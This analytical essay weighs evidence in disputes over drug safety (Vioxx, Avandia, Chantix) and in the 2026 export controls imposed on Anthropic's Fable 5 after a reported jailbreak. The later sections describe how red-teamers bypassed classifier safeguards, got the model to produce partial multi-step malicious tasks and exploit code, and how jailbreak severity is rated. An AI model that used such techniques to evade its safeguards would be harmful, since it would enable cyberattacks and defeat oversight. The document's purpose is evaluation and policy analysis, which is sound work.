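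With 17 heart attacks instead of 20, the likelihood ratio in the example above falls from about 5 to 3.6, and the observer's probability is 78% instead of 84%. The omission did not hide the problem, but it did support the paper's reassurance about most patients. The paper reported that 38% of the heart attacks had occurred in the 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin, and that the difference between the drugs was not significant for everyone else. Including the missing cases raises the count in that larger group from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. That difference still narrowly misses statistical significance, but a threefold difference is a poor reason to tell most patients not to worry.

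### The warning letter of September 2001

In May 2001 Merck issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety Profile of Vioxx". The FDA called that claim "simply incomprehensible" in a warning letter that September, according to *Merck’s Promotion Of Its Arthritis Drug Rofecoxib (VIOXX) Crosses Legal Lines* (2001), in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. The newsletter had told readers in April not to take Vioxx. Its early warning proved right, but it gave the same advice about Celebrex, a similar drug that stayed on the market.

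The FDA's letter said of the naproxen theory that "the situation is not at all clear" and that no adequate studies supported Merck, according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*. The letter did not say that Vioxx caused heart attacks. Merck replied that it stood by the drug's safety. Associated Press' *FDA Orders Merck to End Vioxx Promotions* (2001) described heart experts as divided and wanting more research, which fit the FDA's position but not Merck's. An observer who knew no pharmacology could have seen that Merck was presenting an untested explanation as a finding.

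The FDA was much slower to tell patients. It received the VIGOR results in June 2000 but didn't change the drug's label until April 2002. Senator Charles Grassley complained about this 22-month delay at a hearing published as the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). David Graham, an FDA scientist, testified that the new text was not in the label's "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. If so, the label change prevented almost none of the harm.

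### The test that could have settled it

A trial against placebo (a dummy pill) would have distinguished between the two explanations. People on Vioxx should have had as many heart attacks as people on placebo if naproxen was protective and Vioxx harmless, and more if Vioxx was harmful. Another trial against naproxen, however large, would not have helped, because both explanations predicted more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen.

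Doctors could not ethically leave people with severe arthritis on placebo for years, but Merck could test Vioxx in people who didn't need a painkiller. It was already doing so in the APPROVe trial, which began recruiting people who had had bowel growths removed in February 2000, to see whether Vioxx would stop the growths from coming back. The Vioxx group took half the dose used in VIGOR. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, report that 46 of the 1,287 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for time in the trial, the rate was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

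After the trial's safety board recommended stopping it, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004. The FDA had not asked Merck to do so, according to the agency's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). Merck deserves some credit for withdrawing a drug with annual sales of more than $2.5 billion. *Failing the Public Health* (2004) noted that more than 80 million people had taken it. Graham told the Senate that, if the risks in Merck's two trials applied to everyone who took Vioxx, the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His own study of patient records gave a lower estimate of nearly 28,000.

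A placebo trial designed in 2000 to count heart attacks, with more patients or patients at higher risk, would probably have given an answer before 2004, though it is hard to say how much sooner. In APPROVe, the two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months, so a short trial might have missed the effect, although the researchers noticed that pattern only afterward. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the FDA to require more safety testing, but the agency did not.

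Merck's existing trials also contained some evidence of risk. Pooling its placebo-controlled trials up to June 2001 gives a 35% higher rate of death or clotting problems on Vioxx, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Merck called this analysis flawed, and MDedge noted that everyone who worked on it had consulted for people suing the company. But anyone with the trial data could check the pooled result. On these numbers, observers in 2001 had good reason to suspect that Vioxx was harmful and to demand a placebo trial, but not to be certain.

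Later legal events are a poor guide to who was right in the dispute. According to the Department of Justice, Merck pleaded guilty in 2011 to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, not to hiding heart attacks.

### Avandia: an alarm that later evidence weakened

Avandia (rosiglitazone) lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that some early trials showed more heart problems among patients taking it, and that in 2000 the European regulator asked for a long-term trial, later named RECORD.

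In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 42 trials with 27,847 patients. Many of the trials were unpublished, and their results came from a registry. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on Avandia than on placebo or other drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98% higher.

The lower end of that interval is close to zero, so the finding was fragile. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that none of the 42 trials had been designed to study heart problems and that the result lost its statistical significance under some other methods. When heart attacks are this rare, many small trials have none, and the result depends partly on how the analyst handles those trials. Friedrich and colleagues tried several methods in *Rosiglitazone*. Two critics, Singh and Loke, replied in the same article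 that the estimated risk was similar across methods. Both observations can be true, because a small change in method can make the interval include zero without changing the estimate much.

In July 2007 an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence showed an increased risk, and the FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the label. GlaxoSmithKline answered with early results from the RECORD trial, which showed no increase. The final results came in 2009 and covered 4,447 patients followed for an average of 5.5 years. Some took Avandia with one of two standard diabetes drugs, and the others took both standard drugs. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that the two groups were almost identical in deaths and hospital stays from heart and circulatory disease. Heart attacks were 14% more common on Avandia, with a confidence interval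 from 20% less common to 63% more common.

RECORD therefore did not confirm Nissen and Wolski's finding, but it didn't refute it either, because their 43% lies well inside its interval. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined increase of about 29%, with an interval from 1% to 64%. (This treats odds and rates as interchangeable, which is close enough for rare events.)

RECORD was too small to settle whether Avandia increases heart attacks. The width of its confidence interval implies about 120 heart attacks, and researchers would need roughly 245 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 43% increase. *PPARγ and Its Role in Cardiovascular Diseases* also notes that patients on Avandia took more statins than the control group, which could have hidden some harm because statins prevent heart attacks. The trial did find more heart failure among patients on Avandia.

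In 2010 the FDA tightly restricted Avandia and European regulators took it off the market. Patients and doctors in the RECORD trial had known who was taking the drug, which could have affected the events they reported, so the FDA asked for an independent review. The Duke Clinical Research Institute reassessed the data and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. This answered the concern about biased counting, but the trial's size remained a limitation. On November 25, 2013, the FDA announced it was lifting most of its restrictions.

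Avandia did not return to Europe. The two regulators could reach different decisions about this even if they agreed about the risk. Pioglitazone, a drug of the same type, was available, and pooled trials had not raised the same concern about it. If most patients can switch with little downside, even a one-in-three chance of a real hazard may justify a withdrawal. A regulator that values a second option more could reasonably keep the drug.

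In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report some Avandia safety data to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. This gave people another reason to doubt what it said, but the company could still have been right, or partly right, about the drug.

### Chantix: a warning built on case reports

The FDA approved Chantix (varenicline) in May 2006. The drug eases craving by partly activating the same brain receptor as nicotine. Stories soon appeared in the press and online about people who had become suicidal while taking it, and doctors and patients sent similar reports to the FDA (Davies and Thomas, 2016, *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*). In 2009 the agency required a boxed warning about serious psychiatric effects.

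Reports like these can reveal a problem but can't measure it, because there is no comparison group. Smokers have more mental illness than other people, and quitting can itself cause depression and irritability. If a million people take a harmless drug for 12 weeks, and 0.5% of such people attempt suicide in any year, about 1,150 will do so while taking the drug. Publicity then prompts more people to report, but most reactions are never reported. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* puts the share of serious reactions that go unreported above 90%. The number of reports could therefore be far higher or far lower than the number of people the drug harmed.

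The FDA and its European counterpart therefore asked for a large trial, EAGLES, which ran from November 2011 to January 2015 at 140 centers in 16 countries. It divided 8,144 smokers, about half of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis, among Chantix, the antidepressant bupropion, nicotine patches and placebo. Every participant got pills and a patch, real or dummy, so nobody could tell which treatment they were on. The researchers listed 261 kinds of psychiatric event in advance.

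In 2014, while the EAGLES trial was still running, Pfizer cited earlier studies in asking the FDA to remove the boxed warning. Most members of an advisory panel voted to keep it until the trial was finished. Observers could learn very little from Pfizer's request, because the company was losing sales every month the warning stayed and so had reason to ask even if it expected good results. If it feared bad results, it had even more reason to ask before they arrived.

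The results came out in 2016 and favored Pfizer. Among smokers without a psychiatric diagnosis, 1.3% of those on Chantix had a serious psychiatric event, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among smokers with a diagnosis, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%. *Tobacco use disorder in patients with other mental disorders* reports that the trial found no significant increase in either group. Chantix also helped more people quit than any other treatment in the trial. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

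*Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) points out that "no significant increase" may mean that there is no effect or that the data could not detect one. The first reading is easy to accept for smokers without a psychiatric diagnosis, because their rate of these events was lower on Chantix. For those with a diagnosis, the rate was 1.6 percentage points higher on Chantix, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 points lower to 3.6 points higher, so EAGLES ruled out a large increase in this group but not a modest one.

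The warning also had a downside. In EAGLES, about 22% of people on Chantix were still not smoking at 24 weeks, compared with 9% on placebo. So for every 100 smokers who avoided Chantix because of the warning and used nothing else, about 12 fewer would quit. Davies and Thomas argued in October 2016 that patients and doctors would take the warning to mean that Chantix caused psychiatric harm, which the evidence no longer supported.

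### Who paid for the study

Merck paid for VIGOR and chose to compare Vioxx with naproxen. That made sense for a study of stomach ulcers, but it left the heart attacks open to two explanations. A sponsor can influence results through its choice of comparison drug, dose or trial length, without anyone falsifying data.

The standard evidence on sponsorship is a 2017 review by Cochrane, a research network known for systematic reviews. It combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by a drug or device maker reported favorable results 27% more often than other trials, and favorable conclusions 34% more often. The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the gap. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* cites an earlier version of the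 review as showing that sponsored studies were also less likely to find harms. The 2017 version found only four papers on that question and no clear difference, so the evidence is weakest on harms, which matter most in a safety dispute.

A gap of 27% is real but moderate. If independent trials favored a treatment half the time, sponsored trials would favor it about 64% of the time. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, as with the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded entirely by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

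Published opinions seem to be more closely linked to money than trial results are. In a 2010 BMJ paper, Wang and colleagues examined 202 articles on Avandia and heart attacks. Authors who viewed the risk favorably were more than three times as likely to have financial ties to makers of diabetes drugs as those who viewed it unfavorably. Reviews of secondhand smoke had shown a similar link with tobacco money, and the authors with tobacco ties turned out to be wrong. Nobody can say how often the authors with ties were wrong about Avandia, because its effect on heart attacks remains uncertain. Observers should still discount a company-funded commentary much more heavily than a company-funded trial, because a trial's rules and counted outcomes leave less room for preference.

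### What a company's silence is worth

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 why withheld information should count against whoever withholds it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because if there were seven, he would have said so. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

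Suppose a company knows that its drug causes 0, 1, 2 or 3 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, and outsiders think each number equally likely. If outsiders assume the average, 1.5, when a company stays silent, a company with a 0 or 1 does better by publishing its result. Only companies with a 2 or 3 then have reason to stay silent, so outsiders should assume 2.5. A company with a 2 then does better by publishing too. Only a company with a 3 gains nothing by publishing, so outsiders should assume that a silent company has a 3. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

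The maker of Celebrex published only the first six months of results from a trial, which showed fewer ulcers than on other painkillers. It already had the results for the full 12 months, and these showed no advantage, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. A reader who knew that the trial was meant to run for a year could have assumed that the unpublished results were disappointing.

The argument depends on outsiders knowing that the company has the information. Suppose in the drug example that there is only a 50% chance that the company has run the study. Companies with a 2 or a 3 can then stay silent and be mistaken for companies that have nothing to publish, so silence should raise the estimate from 1.5 to only about 1.8. If outsiders are 90% sure that the study exists, only a company with a 3 stays silent, and the estimate should rise to about 2.5. This is a good reason to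 make companies register trials before starting them, because a registered trial with no published result is much more suspicious than no news at all.

The inference also fails when nobody knows that data are missing. Readers of the VIGOR paper in November 2000 could not hold its three missing heart attacks against Merck, because they did not know about them. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives the example of an early trial of a heart-rhythm drug, in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Nobody published the trial, and doctors kept prescribing drugs of that type.

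Companies can also have innocent reasons for silence, such as patients' privacy, trade secrets or the cost of preparing data. If most honest companies withhold something, withholding it is weak evidence of a problem. Data were openly available for only five of the 409 industry-sponsored trials in the study of highly cited research, so an observer can't infer much when a company doesn't share data from one trial. Withholding data is stronger evidence if the company usually publishes its data, or if the withheld data are its basis for a public claim.

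A legal duty to report data removes most innocent excuses for withholding it, so a company caught doing so looks worse. But outsiders who trust the law will take silence to mean that there is nothing to report, which benefits a company that evades the duty. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* models sellers who face a duty of this kind that is only sometimes enforced. GlaxoSmithKline's guilty plea concerned such a duty. Even so, an observer in 2012 who assumed the worst possible result, as in the apple example, would have been too confident that Avandia was dangerous.

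### Requiring a trial to settle the matter

A regulator doesn't have to guess at a company's motives if it can order a test that will show which side is wrong. The main trials differed in how well they could show this.

| Trial | Why it was run | Patients | Comparison | Main result on the disputed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Merck wanted to show fewer ulcers | 8,076 | Vioxx and naproxen | 20 and 4 heart attacks |
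| APPROVe | Merck wanted to prevent bowel growths | 2,586 | Vioxx and placebo | 46 and 26 people with clotting problems |
| RECORD | European regulator asked for it | 4,447 | Avandia plus one standard drug, and two standard drugs | 14% more heart attacks, from 20% fewer to 63% more |
| EAGLES | US and European regulators asked for it | 8,144 | Chantix, bupropion, patch and placebo | No significant increase in psychiatric events |

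A trial with the right comparison answered the Vioxx question by accident, four years after it arose. For Avandia, the regulator asked for a trial early, but the trial recorded too few heart attacks to settle the question, and everyone knew who was taking which treatment. The Chantix trial, EAGLES, had a placebo group, concealed who was taking which treatment, defined the harm in advance and included the smokers who seemed most at risk. Companies paid for it, but that matters less when regulators have asked for the trial and its rules are fixed before the results come in, although who should choose and pay the testers is a separate problem.

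Because regulators had demanded EAGLES, Pfizer's participation showed little about its confidence or good faith. Volunteering would have been stronger evidence of both, since the company would have chosen to risk an unfavorable result. The trial's result is equally informative about the hazard whether or not the company volunteered.

Regulators who order a trial must also decide what to do until it ends. Vioxx stayed on sale while doctors waited for an answer, and for nearly two years its label omitted the heart attack findings. Chantix carried the FDA's strongest warning while doctors waited for EAGLES. Both interim rules turned out to be wrong, and they harmed patients through heart attacks in the first case and continued smoking in the second.

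## Anthropic and the 2026 export controls on Fable 5

Like the FDA with Vioxx and Chantix, US officials in June 2026 had to act on a suspected hazard before anyone had properly measured it. With about a day to act, they forced Fable 5 off the market before most of the testing was done. The test results supported much of what Anthropic had said about the disputed flaw, but did less to settle the officials' larger worry about whether the model's safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

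### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Only a small group of trusted organizations could use Mythos 5, for defending software against attack. Anyone could use Fable 5, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

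On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. A jailbreak gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. An official said the administration then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

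The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone that night.

On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic had also promised to look for and address security risks, according to DW.

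### The officials' case

The officials' case begins with Anthropic's own warnings. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It had withheld an earlier one, Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability.

The system card for the launch, in which Anthropic published its test results, shows why. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser's code engine in 88.4% of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do to a real company.

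Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, so the public depended on its safeguards for protection. Two days after the release, a major investor in Anthropic told the government that its researchers had found a way around them. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials concluded that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too. The officials could not learn within a day how much the technique would make possible. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none had passed the bar that Mythos set.

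Anthropic's reaction made things worse. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated, and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. A senior official told Fox Business that this "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust. If a company calls its model dangerous and then dismisses a flaw in the safeguards, officials have some reason to doubt its judgment about the next one.

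### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that every company's safeguards have weaknesses and that it had said so at launch. It had tried to ensure that any jailbreak would be either narrow, unlocking only a few things, or very hard to find. It also monitored Fable 5 for successful attacks, and to do this it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it said was losing it goodwill. Fable 5's classifiers blocked so many harmless requests that security professionals joked about them on launch day. A company that didn't care about misuse would have had little reason to annoy its customers this way, so the data requirement and the strict classifiers are modest evidence that Anthropic was sincere.

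A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected. If other public models could find the same software flaws, the order took a useful tool from defenders without depriving attackers of much.

The two sides were partly talking about different hazards. Anthropic mostly defended what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's demonstration, while officials also feared what the model might do if someone developed the technique further.

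### Were the flaws minor?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had tested the model on open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. This broadly supports Anthropic's statement that the vulnerabilities were "previously known", and the demonstration itself gave attackers little new.

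But researchers use flaws they already know about so that they can check the results. That choice doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found in code nobody had checked. Similarly, the figure of 800 cans of soda a day came from how scientists had tested saccharin and didn't measure how dangerous it was.

Anthropic's account of what the model had produced also changed between its two main statements.

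| Subject | June 12 statement | June 30 statement |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | A "potential" narrow jailbreak, for which the government had given only verbal evidence | A method of bypassing the safeguards, found by Amazon researchers |
| What Fable 5 produced | A small number of minor vulnerabilities | A number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one |
| What other models could do | Find the same vulnerabilities (only GPT-5.5 named) | Find the same vulnerabilities (three models named) and write the same exploit code (eight named) |
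| Changes to the safeguards | None announced | A new classifier that blocks the technique, and also blocks more harmless requests |
| The dispute | "A misunderstanding" | "A constructive resolution" |

The biggest omission from Anthropic's June 12 statement was the exploit code. Code that exploits a flaw is a step closer to an attack than finding the flaw, which tells a defender what to repair. Anthropic had already reviewed what it believed was the government's source, so it could probably have mentioned the code. It wrote the statement within hours and promised more details the next day, which may explain the omission. Like the three heart attacks missing from the Vioxx paper, the exploit code didn't change the picture much, but leaving it out favored the company.

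On June 30 Anthropic called the episode "routine defensive cybersecurity work". This seems to conflict with the policy Anthropic published in July, which lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The two are compatible if the code only confirmed that a flaw was real and fell well short of a usable attack. Moussouris described it roughly that way, as scripts for testing repairs, but outsiders can't confirm this without the report.

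### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's best evidence is its comparison across models. The company reported on June 30 that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

Amazon and the government had the report and could check this claim. Lutnick could have reimposed the controls if it had been false, so it is much more credible than a bare assurance. Other observers had to take more on trust because Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates.

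Observers can test whether a risk is unique to one product by comparing what an attacker can do with that product and with the best alternative. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 hardly hinders anyone who wants that code. The order therefore removed almost none of the harm from the hazard that Amazon demonstrated.

However, a test that every model passes can't show which model is the most dangerous. Harder tests in Anthropic's launch system card show a large gap between Mythos 5, without safeguards, and Opus 4.8.

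| Test | Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw that at least crashes a program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench | Complete the steps toward taking over the code engine in Chrome | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Write a working exploit for Firefox's code engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 was somewhat better at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them. Anthropic's comparison therefore answers the claim that Amazon's technique had released a unique ability, but not the concern that a better technique might. Amazon's tests would have been more informative if they had included flaws that only Mythos 5 could exploit. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it gave no results from such a test.

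Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5 without trying to evade the safeguards, which flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 exchanges.

Anthropic soon relaxed its rules on finding software flaws. It released Opus 5 on July 24 and, according to its *System Card* (2026), let any user have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. The model still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Anthropic applied the same policy to Fable 5.1 in September.

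Six weeks after the shutdown, Anthropic was openly offering a service much like the one in dispute. It had a commercial reason to do this, since customers disliked the refusals. But it also risked new controls if the service proved dangerous, which suggests it meant what it had said in June.

### Did a universal jailbreak exist?

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found one for Fable 5, and its launch system card contains a good deal of support:

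- In a public contest, attackers made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one.
- In a private contest on Fable 5 itself, 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak of any kind.
- An outside partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 never complied with a harmful single request.

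Anthropic acknowledged that the contest rules had made attacks harder. Participants could not automate their attacks fully, and they could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private contest was also small. If one attempt in 667 would succeed, 2,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so the contest can't quite rule out a success rate that high. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would then have about a 78% chance of at least one success. (This treats attempts as independent, which they are not, and one success would not amount to a universal jailbreak.)

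UK AISI's results were less reassuring. Within a few hours, its testers developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about attacking computer systems. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, but they were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model.

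UK AISI cautioned that its results were interim, that the testing period was short, and that its testers had needed to adapt their methods to long tasks. It also warned readers not to rank Fable 5's safeguards against those of other models based on the time taken. "Broken within hours" and "experts needed days and still failed" would therefore both be poor summaries.

Anthropic published these findings on the day of the release, before the dispute began. They show that its claim about universal jailbreaks was probably true under its own definition, which requires a technique that unblocks most or all hacking tasks. But the findings are hard to reconcile with some of its later statements. On June 12 it said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either benign responses or minor findings, and on June 30 it still classed the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor. Several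 steps of a malicious task do not sound minor. Anthropic did not explain this, but it may have been counting only what people reported after the release, or it may have judged that UK AISI's partial successes gave attackers nothing they didn't already have.

Anthropic had also predicted in the system card that the classifiers would "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI's results don't contradict the prediction if holding up meant preventing a universal jailbreak, but if it meant refusing dangerous questions, the safeguards failed within hours.

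The later evidence favors Anthropic, but the company's claims became narrower. In July, Anthropic reported that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, had attacked Opus 5's similar safeguards for about 100 hours without finding any "new universal jailbreak strategies". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for that model or for Fable 5. By Anthropic's definition, a critical jailbreak must be easy to find and use as well as universal, so a universal jailbreak that only a few experts could reproduce might not count.

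The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, also examined the safeguards before and after the June changes. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This carries some weight because CAISI could publicly contradict it, but it is still one party's summary of a neutral tester's opinion, without any numbers. CAISI could also have thought the safeguards were the best available and still not good enough for this model.

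### Would the same standard have halted every release?

Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. In April, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, but a rule against any jailbreak would have applied to it and probably to every other leading model.

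But officials had described a different rule. They said they were worried about jailbreaks in models at or above the level of Mythos, and in June only Anthropic had such models. Anthropic's warning was therefore accurate about a standard that the government may never have intended to apply. Similarly, in 1974 the plastics industry's consultants calculated the cost of closing every PVC resin plant.

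Even the narrower rule would have affected more models before long. In July, UK AISI found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated network attacks, although Opus 5 was much worse at writing exploits in Anthropic's tests. Trajectory Labs got Opus 5 to complete one forbidden task. If the government had insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass, it would have had grounds to block the release of Opus 5 too.

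The government let Fable 5 return without requiring it to be fully resistant to jailbreaks, which Anthropic still said was probably impossible for any model. The warning of an industry-wide halt did not come true, partly because officials settled for a repair and a set of promises.

### Who had read Amazon's report?

Amazon competes with Anthropic in building AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. That makes its warning more believable than the same warning from a pure rival. Amazon said little in public to support the warning. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

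The calls from at least five other companies would be strong evidence if each company had found its own jailbreak. If the companies were all repeating Amazon's news, their calls added almost no evidence, like the disciples in Goldman's proof. Accounts differ on which happened. CNAS wrote that officials had heard of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, CyberScoop mentioned Amazon and one other researcher, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one.

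Moussouris, the most important outside expert on Anthropic's side, called the order "heavy-handed and hasty". She had worked on security at Microsoft and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She had also helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work from an international agreement on export controls, so she knew the subject and had opposed overly broad controls for years.

Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. The company could choose a reviewer whose likely answer it knew, much as the tobacco industry could look for sincere doubters. This doesn't make her description of the report wrong, but her favorable verdict is weaker evidence than one from a reviewer both sides had picked. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that an unnamed official objected to her for a different reason, saying the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't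 affect whether Haiku 4.5 can write the same code.

Observers could also have counted Moussouris twice. Ma (2026) reported on June 13 that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research thought it was not geared toward attacks. The executive was probably Moussouris, who believed two days later that she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

Moussouris made a prediction that outsiders could check. She wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed, and any attempt would only weaken the model for defense". By June 30, Anthropic had reported that its new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

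On a plain reading, she was wrong that nobody could fix the problem and right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She could reply that Anthropic had blocked one technique without removing the ability behind it, and that a small change might get past the classifier. The 99% figure doesn't answer this, because it covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Her claim about usefulness to defenders held up better, since Anthropic later reduced the number of false alarms and allowed everyone to search source code for flaws.

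Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. Moussouris also signed, but she said her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so they would have been about as likely to sign whether its contents were trivial or alarming. Their signatures are almost no evidence about the jailbreak itself, but they are better evidence about the harm done by the order, because the signers used AI models for defense and knew what they would lose.

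The letter also said that models like Mythos were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Anthropic's own tests support the claim about finding flaws, where the gap was small, but not the claim about attacks, where Mythos 5 wrote ten times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Moussouris predicted that many foreign and freely downloadable models would match Fable and Mythos within months. UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading American models in hacking ability, but this is a weak test of her prediction because it came only a month later.

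UK AISI was a better source on the safeguards than any of these people. It had tested the safeguards itself, had no stake in sales of Fable 5, and stated the limits of its results before anyone was arguing about them.

### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. CNAS proposed a scale on June 26. Anthropic outlined its own four days later and in July published a fuller draft, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

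| Question | CNAS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm could the unlocked help do? | "Unlocks" | "Capability gain" |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | "Universality" | "Breadth of capability gain" |
| How easily can others get hold of it? | "Diffusion" | "Discoverability" |
| Does it work on long, multi-step tasks? | "Depth" | No separate measure |
| How much effort does an attack take? | No separate measure | "Ease of weaponization" |
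| How do the answers combine? | No formula | A level from 0 to 4 |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if it seems too low but may never lower it. This limits a company's ability to downplay an embarrassing finding, although the company could still give low initial scores.

Unlike the other measures, capability gain compares the jailbroken model with tools that attackers already have. If the gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy to use it is. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything the Amazon jailbreak unlocked, so by that account it would probably score 0. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, so observers should be wary of a result that favors the company. Still, the comparison is sensible, and CNAS also gives a low rating to help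 that people can already get elsewhere.

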